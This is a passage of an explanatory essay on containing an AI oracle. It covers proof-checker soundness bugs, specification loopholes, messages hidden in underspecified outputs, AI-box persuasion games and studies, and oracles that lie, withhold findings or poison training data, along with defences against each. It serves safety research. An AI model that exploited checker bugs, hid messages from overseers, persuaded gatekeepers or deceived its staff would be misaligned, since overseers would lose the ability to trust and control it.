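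#### Does it prove that statement?

A proof can also prove a statement that looks like the right theorem but means something else. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who announce results, warns that Lean's notation is flexible enough for someone to redefine the natural numbers or the operations on them, and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

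To rule this out, volunteers put the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Lean's reference manual recommends the same procedure for proofs from untrusted sources. People write the statement in a trusted setting, a tool called Comparator builds the proof inside a sandbox, and the final check runs outside the sandbox, where malicious code in the source can't reach it. Alice described a very similar procedure, though hers also included thermite.

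#### Does it exploit a fault in the checker?

Lean's kernel, the small program at its centre, checks every step of a proof. A fault in the kernel might let a false proof through, so volunteers ran several other checkers on the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results. A checker called nanoda, which shares no code with Lean's kernel, accepted the proof after 28 minutes, and another called con-leche accepted it after a little over three. A separate check showed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Some older versions of the checkers could not read the file, but none of them rejected the proof.

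### Faults in the checkers

The fourth question matters in practice, because people and AI systems found several faults in Lean during 2026. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a false theorem. One is enough to destroy all confidence in the checker, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

A July release note from Lean (2026) describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit the bug only while running alongside the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. The recommended procedure with Comparator was safe from the bug.

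A second bug in the same month was more worrying. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for changing one whole number into another. Both the kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the two programs accepted it because of unrelated mistakes. A fix for nanoda already existed, and Lean's developers produced one for the kernel within an hour of the report. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work, but only if people keep all of them up to date.

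The episode also shows the limits of relying on the number of checkers. As with the layers of a container, a second checker with independent mistakes helps a great deal against accidental errors, but an author who knows the mistakes can build one proof that exploits a mistake in each checker. Checkers that share a design offer even less protection. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's method. An AI system at OpenAI that specialises in security later found more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

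In September the security firm Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault, again with the help of GPT-5.6. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes an operation on text for which Lean's definition gives one result and the compiled program gives another. A proof that relies on both can derive a contradiction, and from that prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. But a proof that trusts compiled programs has to declare an additional axiom, so anyone who lists its axioms will notice. The Riemann proof used Lean version 4.33.1, which has this fault, but it declares only the three standard axioms, so it cannot have depended on the fault.

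The most thorough remedy is a checker proved never to accept a false theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes building such a checker, con-leche, after the summer's bugs and finishing it shortly before Alpöge's release. Its formal proof holds as long as set theory is consistent. The proof addresses mistakes in the program and doubts about Lean's logic, but not faults in the hardware that runs the checker.

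Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. That is reassuring about present models, but training could change it. If developers reward a model whenever a checker accepts its proof, a false proof that passes gets the same reward as a real one, and finding a bug may be easier than proving a hard theorem. A contained oracle with its own aims would have a further reason to look for bugs. The laboratory should therefore run several up-to-date checkers, at least one of which has itself been proved correct, and keep the oracle from learning which ones it uses.

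### What the Riemann case does not test

Claude worked on the proof without being contained, and it received more than a single question. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly over months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes finding a simpler problem where two ideas worked together, and steering Claude to the right counterpart of it. Claude then went much further and suggested the step that Alpöge found most astonishing.

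A provability oracle would have to work without any of this. Its users could not discuss ideas with it, or suggest a better attempt after seeing one fail. If they did, the oracle could use the conversation to influence an expert, and the checker would verify only the final result. However, most of the results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to the same Quanta report. This suggests that an AI can prove a good deal without guidance, although perhaps not the hardest theorems.

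A proof checker also does not verify the explanation that comes with a proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's result on fluid flow, which came with both a written proof and a Lean proof, and found that the two did not correspond. The Lean proof can be correct while the written one contains a mistake, because an AI that translates an argument into Lean may change it until it compiles. An oracle could therefore give the laboratory a valid proof with a misleading explanation. The staff can avoid this by releasing only the checker's one-bit result, but then they learn that their theorem is true without learning why.

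### Programs that come with proofs

The same method works for software, because a claim about what a program does is also a mathematical statement. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who described the basic AI drives, proposed making such proofs the foundation of AI safety. People would write down what a program must and must not do. An AI would supply the program along with a proof that it meets those requirements, and computers would run only programs with valid proofs. They also hoped that AI could rewrite what a neural network has learned as ordinary code that people can verify. Their central argument, which also underlies Alice's oracle, is that no AI can prove something false, however capable it is, so people can use its work without trusting it.

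Lean's website has a small example program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. One of the theorems about the program shows that if it finds nothing, the number is not in that part of the list. A programmer could test a million lists and still miss the one that goes wrong, but the theorem covers every sorted list the program can receive. If the list is unsorted, the proof is still valid but doesn't guarantee that the program's answer is correct.

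How often AI can write such programs depends on the language. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for code with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. These figures are more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres, took people about 20 working years to write and is about 500,000 lines long. Hales reports that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, took 11 days to generate and was 26 times as long.

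A low success rate also matters less here, because the checker rejects the failures. If each attempt has an independent 27% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 96% of the time (1 − 0.73^10). In practice, a model that fails once on a hard task is more likely to fail again, so repeated attempts help less than they would if attempts were independent.

Verified software can hold up well under attack. One researcher had Claude attack a program for handling compressed files, written and verified in Lean, with about 105 million test inputs over roughly 19 hours. Claude found no faults in the verified part, but it found two problems elsewhere. Certain files could make the program stop working, which no specification had forbidden, and the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses had a memory fault. The second problem calls for more verification, which people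 have begun to extend to the software around an AI. The first is harder to solve, because verification covers only the requirements that somebody has written down.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Suppose the laboratory has its new drug and asks the oracle for a program that calculates doses. The staff know that more than 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight is poisonous, so for every weight *w* in kilograms they require

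dose(*w*) ≤ 10*w*.

The oracle returns a program that always prints 0, with a valid proof. The staff notice the problem and add a second requirement, that the dose be at least 5*w*. The next program gives everybody the maximum, 10*w*, and again the proof is correct. But patients with weak kidneys clear the drug at half the normal rate, so this dose poisons them, and nothing in the specification covered kidney function. Later a hospital that records weights in pounds enters 154 for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms, and the program prescribes 1,540 milligrams when the limit is 700, which is also consistent with the proof.

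An honest programmer could make all of these mistakes, but an oracle with its own aims could look for them on purpose. It could also hide a message in its choice among the many programs that meet the specification. In general, the more a specification leaves open, the wider this output channel. For the 70-kilogram patient, the specification allows any whole number of milligrams from 350 to 700, and those 351 choices are enough to hide about eight bits in every prescription. If the staff instead require exactly 7 milligrams per kilogram, rounded to the nearest milligram, every correct program must give the same dose, so the dose can't carry a message. The oracle may still be able to send one through the program's running time.

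A comment on the LessWrong essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* lists several ways a specification can go wrong. What people want may differ from what they say they want, from what somebody else then writes in Lean, and from what they ought to have wanted. The dose calculator fails in more than one of these ways. Its authors wanted to protect patients with weak kidneys but never said so, and they said "weight" without asking which units the hospital used.

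People could ask an AI to translate their wishes into a specification, but someone would then have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the problem is harder than the halting problem. Like the impossibility theorem about containment, this result covers all possible texts, and people can still get a particular one right. Two teams could write the specification separately and ask the oracle to prove that the two versions are equivalent. If they are not, the difference will probably show what one team forgot. The staff can also check that the specification rules out known bad programs, such as the one that always prints 0. Neither method would find the kidney problem if nobody on either team had thought of kidneys.

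*Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using formal methods to supervise AI, considers this division of labour acceptable. As AI arguments become too hard for experts to follow, formal proof means people only have to confirm that the statement is the one they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, this leaves them far less to check, one line instead of 17 million. The reduction is much smaller when the statement needs thousands of lines of definitions, and an oracle that writes those definitions can influence what people think it has proved.

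### Which questions have a formal statement

In an interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura said that if people can express what they care about in a program as mathematics, they can verify it with Lean. Many useful requests can be fully expressed this way, and others only partly.

| Request | What a checker can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of a conjecture | The conjecture follows from the axioms | That anybody will understand why |
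| A faster search program | It gives the right result for every permitted input | That users will supply only permitted inputs |
| A smaller circuit for a chip | It computes the same results as a trusted design | That the factory will make it without defects |
| A molecule that blocks an enzyme | A given mathematical model predicts strong binding | That the model matches a living cell |
| A design for a safe AI | The design has a certain mathematical property | That having the property makes it safe |

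The first three requests suit a contained oracle well. People already have the statements or can write them, and a wrong answer wastes only the time it takes to reject it. Many other requests are of the same kind, such as those for code that encrypts messages, timetables that must satisfy fixed rules, and faster versions of working programs.

A proof can make the staff certain that the model predicts strong binding for the molecule, but the model is a simplification, and the oracle may choose a molecule for which the prediction is wrong. A specification for the whole drug would need a mathematical description of the human body accurate enough to include every harm the staff care about, and nobody has one.

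The AI design presents a similar problem for a different reason. A design is already a mathematical object, so checking it doesn't depend on laboratory measurements, but researchers lack a definition of "safe" without loopholes. Bob thought his field would gain only a month from a machine that could prove anything, because its researchers were still looking for the right theorem to give the machine.

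## Answers that people have to judge

A proof checker cannot verify most of what the laboratory wants to know. The staff might ask which disease to study next, why a molecule works or how to run a trial. They might also want ordinary code or training examples for their next model. No program can confirm that such an answer is good, so a person has to read it and decide whether to act on it.

An oracle's answer may persuade its reader to do something unwise. It may be false, or leave out information the oracle has. It may also carry content that no reader can see. Even a true and complete answer may help people who want to do harm.

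### Persuading the gatekeeper

People often respond to the claim that a gatekeeper can always say no by citing the games in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and talked his way out. The first two took place over private text chat in March and July 2002. He promised Nathan Russell $10 and David McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules, which he said he had already followed when he played the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for an agreed time, at least two hours in the early games, but may resist in any way, including dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced. The person playing the AI may lie but may not make real offers or threats. That player also decides how every test in the story turns out, so if the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the cure works. The gatekeeper decides without consulting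 a committee or friends. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who had offered thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, another player, Tuxedage, reports losing two games after an earlier win.

Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers were nothing like a random sample. His policy was to play only against people who wanted to box a superhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them, though he relaxed it for the last three games. Even with a random sample, three successes in five games would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Because the conversations are secret, nobody else can judge whether his arguments would work on a professional, or whether something about the game itself made the gatekeepers give in. He keeps them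 secret because, he says, anyone who read one would insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The games show that people can be certain that nothing the AI says will persuade them to open the box, and then open it within hours. They don't show how often this happens, or what would happen if the gatekeeper could end the conversation and needed a colleague's consent to open the box. A person played the AI, and a superintelligence might be much more persuasive.

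The rules also favor the gatekeeper by counting only a voluntary release as a win for the AI's player. If the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint that a real AI could use to get out, the AI's player has still not won, although accepting it in the laboratory would be a disaster.

#### What larger studies have measured

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. On average, the conversations moved people's agreement with a statement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by an estimated 15.9 points. In those conditions, about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

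These results suggest that the laboratory gains some safety by accepting written answers and forbidding discussion, because a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message on the same subject. Hiding the staff's identities may help less than the containment guidelines suggest, because telling the models about the person they were talking to added less than half a point. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model with ten times the computing power added only about 1.6 points. If that trend continued, persuasiveness would grow gradually with scale. The results show no level at which a model could talk anybody into anything, though they come from systems far weaker than the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

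Restricting the length and speed of a model's replies also helps. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models shifted people's views by about 14 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the topics and done eight hours of paid research, shifted them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching. When the models had to keep their replies to about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, they lost their lead over the coached debaters but still moved people by nearly ten points.

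The restriction seems to work by reducing the number of claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). This poor judgment is a worse result for the laboratory than the persuasion itself, because the plan depends on staff noticing when an answer is wrong.

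The effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the study with debaters, it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. A rule requiring a month's wait between proposing to loosen the container and doing so would therefore remove much of the influence of a single conversation, as long as the oracle could not repeat the conversation in the meantime.

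A model's effect on people's opinions is partly separate from its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second, a short conversation with a model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition under their own name. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Providing facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least. The laboratory therefore can't rely on asking its gatekeepers every week whether they still think the oracle should stay in. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which is a reason not to choose a gatekeeper who already sympathizes with the oracle.

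#### How far this applies to a trained gatekeeper

None of these experiments asked a trained person to break a rule. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and signing a petition has far milder consequences than releasing a dangerous machine. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on preparation. Some of its 3,208 American participants read a short warning that models can have instructions to persuade and may present facts selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48%. In one of the two studies, some people were also told which side the model would argue, and this made no clear difference. A professional gatekeeper with months of training might resist much better than someone who has read one paragraph, but about half the effect remained after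 the warning.

Persuasion is also weaker when a model has to fit it into conversations about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely views vary), while a single open argument moved another group by 0.36. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the message. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased, so the attempt was not completely hidden.

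An oracle that slipped remarks about its own confinement into answers about chemistry would have the same difficulty. But the staff have asked it which drug to make, so it wouldn't have to change the subject to influence their choice. Velez and colleagues also told their chatbot to be restrained and didn't train it to persuade.

On this evidence, a warned gatekeeper who reads short written answers and must wait before acting is much harder to persuade than a member of the public in a live chat. The evidence can't establish that such a person is safe against a system much better at persuasion than any model in these studies. The averages also don't show how often a person gives way completely, which matters most for a box. In the study with debaters, 48% of people who initially opposed the statement ended up supporting it after talking to an unrestricted model, compared with 24% to 34% after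 talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

### False answers and withheld ones

Even if the gatekeeper is immune to persuasion and only wants to know whether the drug is safe, the oracle may say the drug is safe when it knows it isn't. The way people train the oracle can cause this even if it has no wish to deceive.

In the 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrated the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the diamond through a camera. If a thief tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond, the people see nothing wrong, but the AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. They want to train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from what it knows, but it could learn instead to answer whatever a person watching the camera would believe.

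Suppose the laboratory's staff train two oracles with the same knowledge of chemistry. The first reports what it knows, and the second reports what it predicts the staff would conclude. The staff ask each oracle whether 10,000 molecules are poisonous and mark the answers against their own judgement, which is wrong in 50 cases. If the first oracle's chemistry is perfect and the second predicts the staff perfectly, the first scores 9,950 and the second scores 10,000. Training therefore favours the oracle that repeats the staff's mistakes. If the staff throw out every question they might have got wrong, both oracles score full marks, and training does not favour the honest one.

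The two give different answers only when the staff are mistaken, which is when the staff most need help. More capable oracles don't solve this problem, because they are also better at predicting people.

The staff could partly remedy this by using questions where the truth came out later. For example, they could show the oracle only the early results for an old drug, from which experts wrongly concluded that it was safe, and reward it for predicting the harm that doctors found afterwards. This would penalise an oracle that predicts what experts believed at the time, but not one that predicts what people eventually find out, which would still mislead the staff about any harm that nobody ever discovers. Bengio's team tries to avoid the problem earlier, by recording each human judgement in the training data as something a person said and keeping it separate from the facts.

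The kind of oracle that training produces may depend on which kind is easier to learn. A system that knew a lot about chemistry and almost nothing about people might learn more easily to report the chemistry. But a language model has learned from the start to predict what people write, so it already has most of what it needs to predict their conclusions.

An oracle could also hold back what it knows. If it reports "I found no serious risk", there might be none, it might have missed one, or it might have chosen not to mention one. The staff can estimate its ability to find risks by testing it on unpublished cases. If it identifies the danger in 95 of 100 old molecules whose test results were kept private, then its finding no danger in a new molecule is good evidence that the molecule is safe, unless the oracle can tell which questions are tests.

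#### How well people spot bad advice

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out that the advice was bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people reasoning questions and then let them discuss five of their answers with a language model. For some people, the model argued for the right answer in each of the first four discussions, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they later followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. When they didn't, they followed the unhelpful model 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in that case.

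A good record also gave the model influence that it could misuse. After four honest discussions, it could still talk people into a false answer in the fifth. Like the people who had no feedback, the laboratory will often have to judge without it, because some of a drug's harms take ten years to appear. The laboratory could ask some questions whose answers it will learn within days, but an oracle that is honest on those may not be honest on questions that take years to check.

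#### Advisers who may be lying

Chess is convenient for studying deceptive advice because a strong chess program can rate every suggestion afterwards. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed training four AIs: an opponent, a player that takes advice, a friendly oracle and an oracle with the opposite aim. The player would choose a move before and after hearing the advice, which would show how much the advice mattered.

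People have since tried a version of this. *Deception chess*, a recruiting post by LordWilmgaddark on Chess.com, sets out the rules. An inexperienced player faces a chess program of medium strength and can talk to three much better players. Two of them are trying to make the player lose, and the player doesn't know which adviser is honest. *Deception Chess* describes the first game in a series that the LessWrong user Zane organised. In that game, a player called Alex A faced the program Komodo 12 under these rules.

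The set-up deliberately makes it hard to find the truth by comparing answers. Bostrom expected isolated oracles to agree on the truth more easily than on a lie, but here the two liars can back the same bad move, and a player who goes with the majority will follow them. The player has to test the advice another way, such as by asking each adviser what the opponent will do next and seeing whose predictions come true.

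*AI debate* turned the idea into a puzzle in which readers judge an argument between two supposed AI advisers, one of them deceptive. In one chess position, a player chose a move that left them about two pawns behind, when the honest adviser's move would have left them about two pawns ahead. Afterwards the player thought that with enough time they could have become about 85% confident of the right choice. They also thought it mattered a lot whether each adviser could see the other's answers, because one who can't doesn't know which lies will be exposed.

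There were too few of these informal games to estimate how often people see through liars. Chess is easier than the laboratory's problem in some ways, because both sides can see the whole board and the result is known within hours. But the laboratory's staff can often try a small part of a plan, see what happens and stop, while a chess player can't take a move back.

### Content that readers cannot see

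A reader can judge only what is visible in an answer. A small molecule leaves little room for hidden content, because its whole structure fits into a few hundred bits. Ordinary code leaves far more. The staff can read a program and run it on test cases, but they may miss a fault that appears only for one particular input. If the program accepts any 64-bit number, a computer testing a billion numbers per second would need about 585 years to try them all. A proof can cover every input, but it requires a written statement of what the program must do, which most code lacks.

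The staff can reduce the danger by using the oracle's program as a source of ideas and writing their own version. This takes time, and their version may be slower than the original, but a fault then carries over only if it is part of an idea that the staff have understood well enough to rebuild.

Training data is the hardest case, because a reader may understand every item in it and still not know how it will affect a model trained on it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave one language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate long lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a second model on the lists. The second model also came to prefer owls. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, and traits also passed through code and written reasoning.

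The numbers contained no message that a person could decode. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. A likely explanation is that a trait changes a model's weights in a way that slightly affects everything it writes. If another model with nearly the same weights learns to imitate that writing, its own weights move in the same direction. So if the laboratory wants to train a model on its oracle's data, it should use one built from a different base model.

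The trait spread by accident in those experiments, but an oracle with its own aims could try to spread one on purpose by writing harmless-looking data that would make the next model misaligned. The laboratory could run the data through a safety screen, a program that rejects suspicious examples, and train only on what passes.

A clean result from a screen is weak evidence, though, if the author of the data could practise against it. Suppose a harmful set of data has a 1% chance of passing, and the laboratory lets the oracle revise and resubmit until something passes. After 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one harmful set has passed is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). Retries are harmless with a proof checker, which rejects every false proof, but a screen makes mistakes, and each retry is another chance to find one. Explaining why an attempt failed makes the next more likely to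 succeed. The laboratory should keep the screen secret, limit the number of submissions and test the data on a small, confined model before using it on anything larger, although the larger model may react differently.

### True answers that help the wrong people

An honest oracle can still cause harm if its answers reach the wrong people. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker et al., 2026) starts with an everyday example. Claude Opus 5.5 refused when somebody asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy. When the request came from somebody who feared that a coworker would do this to them, it listed the likely tactics and gave examples, which a bully could also get by asking in the same way.

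Perhaps a clever enough AI could find advice that helps only the victim. Mattsson and colleagues test this with games in which a defender and an attacker each gain what the other loses. In a simple case, a guard can watch one of two stores and a thief can rob one. The first store holds goods worth $3 million and the second $1 million. The guard does best by choosing at random, with a three-quarters chance of watching the first store, because the thief can then expect $750,000 at either store.

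A thief who knows this plan can easily work out the best reply. Suppose the thief robs the first store with probability *q*. In millions of dollars, the guard expects to lose 1 − *q* by watching the first store and 3*q* by watching the second. The thief's best mixture makes these equal:

1 − *q* = 3*q*, so *q* = 1/4.

Anyone can solve a game this small. In games with enormous numbers of options, finding either side's best strategy from scratch may take a long series of steps that extra computers can't do in parallel. But once somebody knows the defender's best strategy, the attacker's follows from a set of equations like the one above, which many computers can solve quickly together. The main theorem says that three things cannot all be true if the attacker can do every calculation that the defender can and can also solve such equations:

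1. In every game, the advice lets the defender work out the best defence.
2. In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out the best attack.
3. Both sides receive the same advice and can understand it equally well.

If the first and third hold, the attacker can also work out the best defence, and from that the best attack, so the second fails. The theorem covers nearly all games of this type, except those with exact ties that tiny random changes would remove.

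The advice is still valuable to the defender, because a guard who follows it has an expected loss of at most $750,000, whatever the thief knows. The attacker also gains, by no longer making mistakes. The theorem does not cover advice that is slightly worse than perfect, or conflicts in which both sides could gain.

A second model is about facts instead of calculations, and in it public advice can be worth nothing. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the defender and the attacker each search one. If only one of them finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2.

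- **Nobody knows where it is.** The players are in the same position, so each gets 1/2 on average.
- **The AI tells only the defender.** The defender always finds it. Half the time the attacker guesses right and they share it, and half the time the defender keeps it all. The defender's average is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4.
- **The AI tells both.** Both go to the right place and share the treasure, so the defender is back to 1/2.

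The laboratory would face a similar situation if it asked its oracle for flaws in hospital software. Reporting the flaws privately would let the hospitals repair them, but publishing them would start a race between the people repairing the software and the people attacking it.

Choosing which facts to publish can help the defender. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them, public information lets the defender win outright, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. If the AI reveals everything, the defender averages 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it reveals the situation only in the first two, the defender averages 3/4. But working out what to reveal can be extremely hard, even in simple security games.

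An AI's silence can also reveal information. In another of their examples, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can't tell which. Without an AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets a payoff of 2. Suppose an AI can publicly prove that the defender is strong. It does so whenever the defender is strong, because the attacker then gives up and the defender gets 3. When the AI is silent, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff is then (3 − 10)/2 = −3.5, which is worse than the 2 it gets without the AI's help.

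Containment helps with both problems. The theorem assumes that the AI can't tell who receives its advice, but a container can send every answer to a small group of people the laboratory has vetted. A defender can also avoid the trap of silence by committing in advance to a rule about which subjects the AI will never discuss, and a container can enforce that rule. Neither measure helps once the answer has to be shared outside the laboratory. The staff can keep a list of software flaws private for a few weeks, but they can't sell a drug without letting other chemists examine it. Forecasts pose a related problem because publishing one can make it come true.

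### From one bit to training data

The staff can safely accept more kinds of answer if they use the best available check for each. The table lists the kinds roughly in order of how much freedom they give an oracle, from least to most.

| Kind of answer | Available check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| One bit, such as yes or no | Wait for the outcome, or put the question to several isolated oracles | A true answer can still steer decisions, and many answers together can carry a message |
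| A choice from a fixed list | Staff examine every option before they ask | The oracle picks the option with a flaw that nobody knows about |
| A numerical forecast | A program scores it once the outcome is known | People react to the forecast and change the outcome |
| A formal proof | Several proof checkers | The statement differs from what people meant |
| Code with a proof | A proof checker compares it with the specification | The specification leaves out something important |
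| A molecule or other physical design | Laboratory tests, then trials | Harm appears later than the tests can detect |
| An explanation or advice | Independent experts, short messages and a delay before acting | The answer persuades without being true, or reports only what people already believe |
| A plan | Review, then small steps that people can reverse | The steps look harmless separately and have an effect together that nobody foresaw |
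| Ordinary code | Human review, tests and a sandbox, or a rewrite by staff | A fault appears only for an input that nobody tried |
| Training data | A secret screen with few retries, then tests on a small confined model from a different base | The data passes every check and still changes how a larger model behaves |

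## Would restricted answers be enough, and would developers accept the limits?

A laboratory that accepts only the safest kinds of answer can still get theorems, verified programs, forecasts and the names of promising molecules. Whether these are enough depends on what the laboratory needs them for. The laboratory also has to be willing to keep the restrictions when a competitor's system can send emails and run experiments.

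### Ending the danger or reducing it

Yudkowsky requires a contained system to help stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and no other demand on such a system is harder to meet. By that standard, the laboratory's drug and a proof-only oracle are both worth very little.

Requiring a plan to stop everyone else also changes how much a gain in safety is worth. Suppose an unconfined system has a 50% chance of being safe and, if safe, an 80% chance of stopping everyone else. It would succeed 40% of the time. Suppose an oracle has a 90% chance of being safe but, if safe, only a 10% chance of stopping everyone else through its answers. It would succeed 9% of the time. Someone who counts only complete success should choose the unconfined system, even though it is five times as likely to cause a disaster itself.

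The main disagreement is over the 81% of cases in which the oracle is safe but its answers don't decide the outcome. Yudkowsky expects other groups to catch up within a few years, so he would count nearly all of these cases as delayed disasters. People who expect slower or more manageable progress would value them for the years of improvement in medicine, computer security and alignment research. Each flaw people repair in a hospital's software leaves an escaped AI one fewer way in, even if no single repair is decisive.

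OpenAI is closer to the second view. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company hopes that automated research will help solve alignment, secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. It plans to use AI researchers that work under human supervision, which is less restrictive than a box. The trouble with relying on steady gains is that people can describe almost any useful project as a contribution to safety, and nobody knows how many would be enough.

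### Which alignment questions a contained system could take

Steady gains would matter most in alignment research, and some of its questions do have a safe form. The staff could ask the oracle for an input that makes their new model lie to its users. Such inputs are hard to find but easy to check, because the staff can run the model on them in a sandbox and see what it does. If the oracle finds nothing, the staff learn as little as they would from a missing proof. They could also list their own ideas for training methods and have the oracle pick which to test. A winner of Armstrong's contest suggested something similar for objections to a plan.

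A more ambitious request is for a readable program to replace part of a neural network. People would first define a language of simple programs they can understand, then ask for the shortest program in that language that agrees with the network on 99% of a million test cases, breaking ties alphabetically. Only one program fits that description, so the oracle can't use its choice of answer to hide a message or a deliberate flaw.

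The staff can extract the program with yes-or-no questions. They first find its length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, then ask whether each bit is 0, in order. A 500-bit program takes a little over 500 questions. The finished program confirms that a suitable one exists, and an interactive proof could in principle confirm that no shorter or earlier one does. The oracle can still refuse to answer, and the proofs might take far more computing power than the search. It is also unclear whether any language simple enough to read could match a modern network.

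The most important questions don't fit any of these forms. Nobody can write a specification for a good goal, and nobody can score a forecast about whether a training method will still work on a system that could overpower us until somebody has built that system. A contained oracle could therefore speed up much alignment work, but people would still have to make the final judgement with whatever evidence they had by then.

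### Where answers are scarce

In some sciences, restricting an AI's answers seems to reduce their usefulness surprisingly little. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Nearly all the answers were designed to be numbers that a program could compare with the expert's solution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of about $2.33 each.

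Chandra and colleagues also ran the test in sandboxes without web access, where the models could still write and run their own programs. Astra solved 46 problems without web access, three fewer than with it, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. The researchers ran each test only once, so Astra's drop could be chance. A container that released only a six-digit number, which carries about 20 bits, would have delivered nearly all of the benefit.

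Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first. When the experts checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right. If the laboratory had been training an oracle against those solutions, it would have penalised the oracle for giving correct answers.

However, somebody already knew the answers to these questions. For a new calculation, the staff would need another check, such as comparing the results of several isolated models. The problems also required only established techniques. Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an agent working alone. In their experience, agents that have to invent problems dwell on details that physicists find dull. That weakness matters less for an oracle than for an independent researcher, because people choose the oracle's questions.

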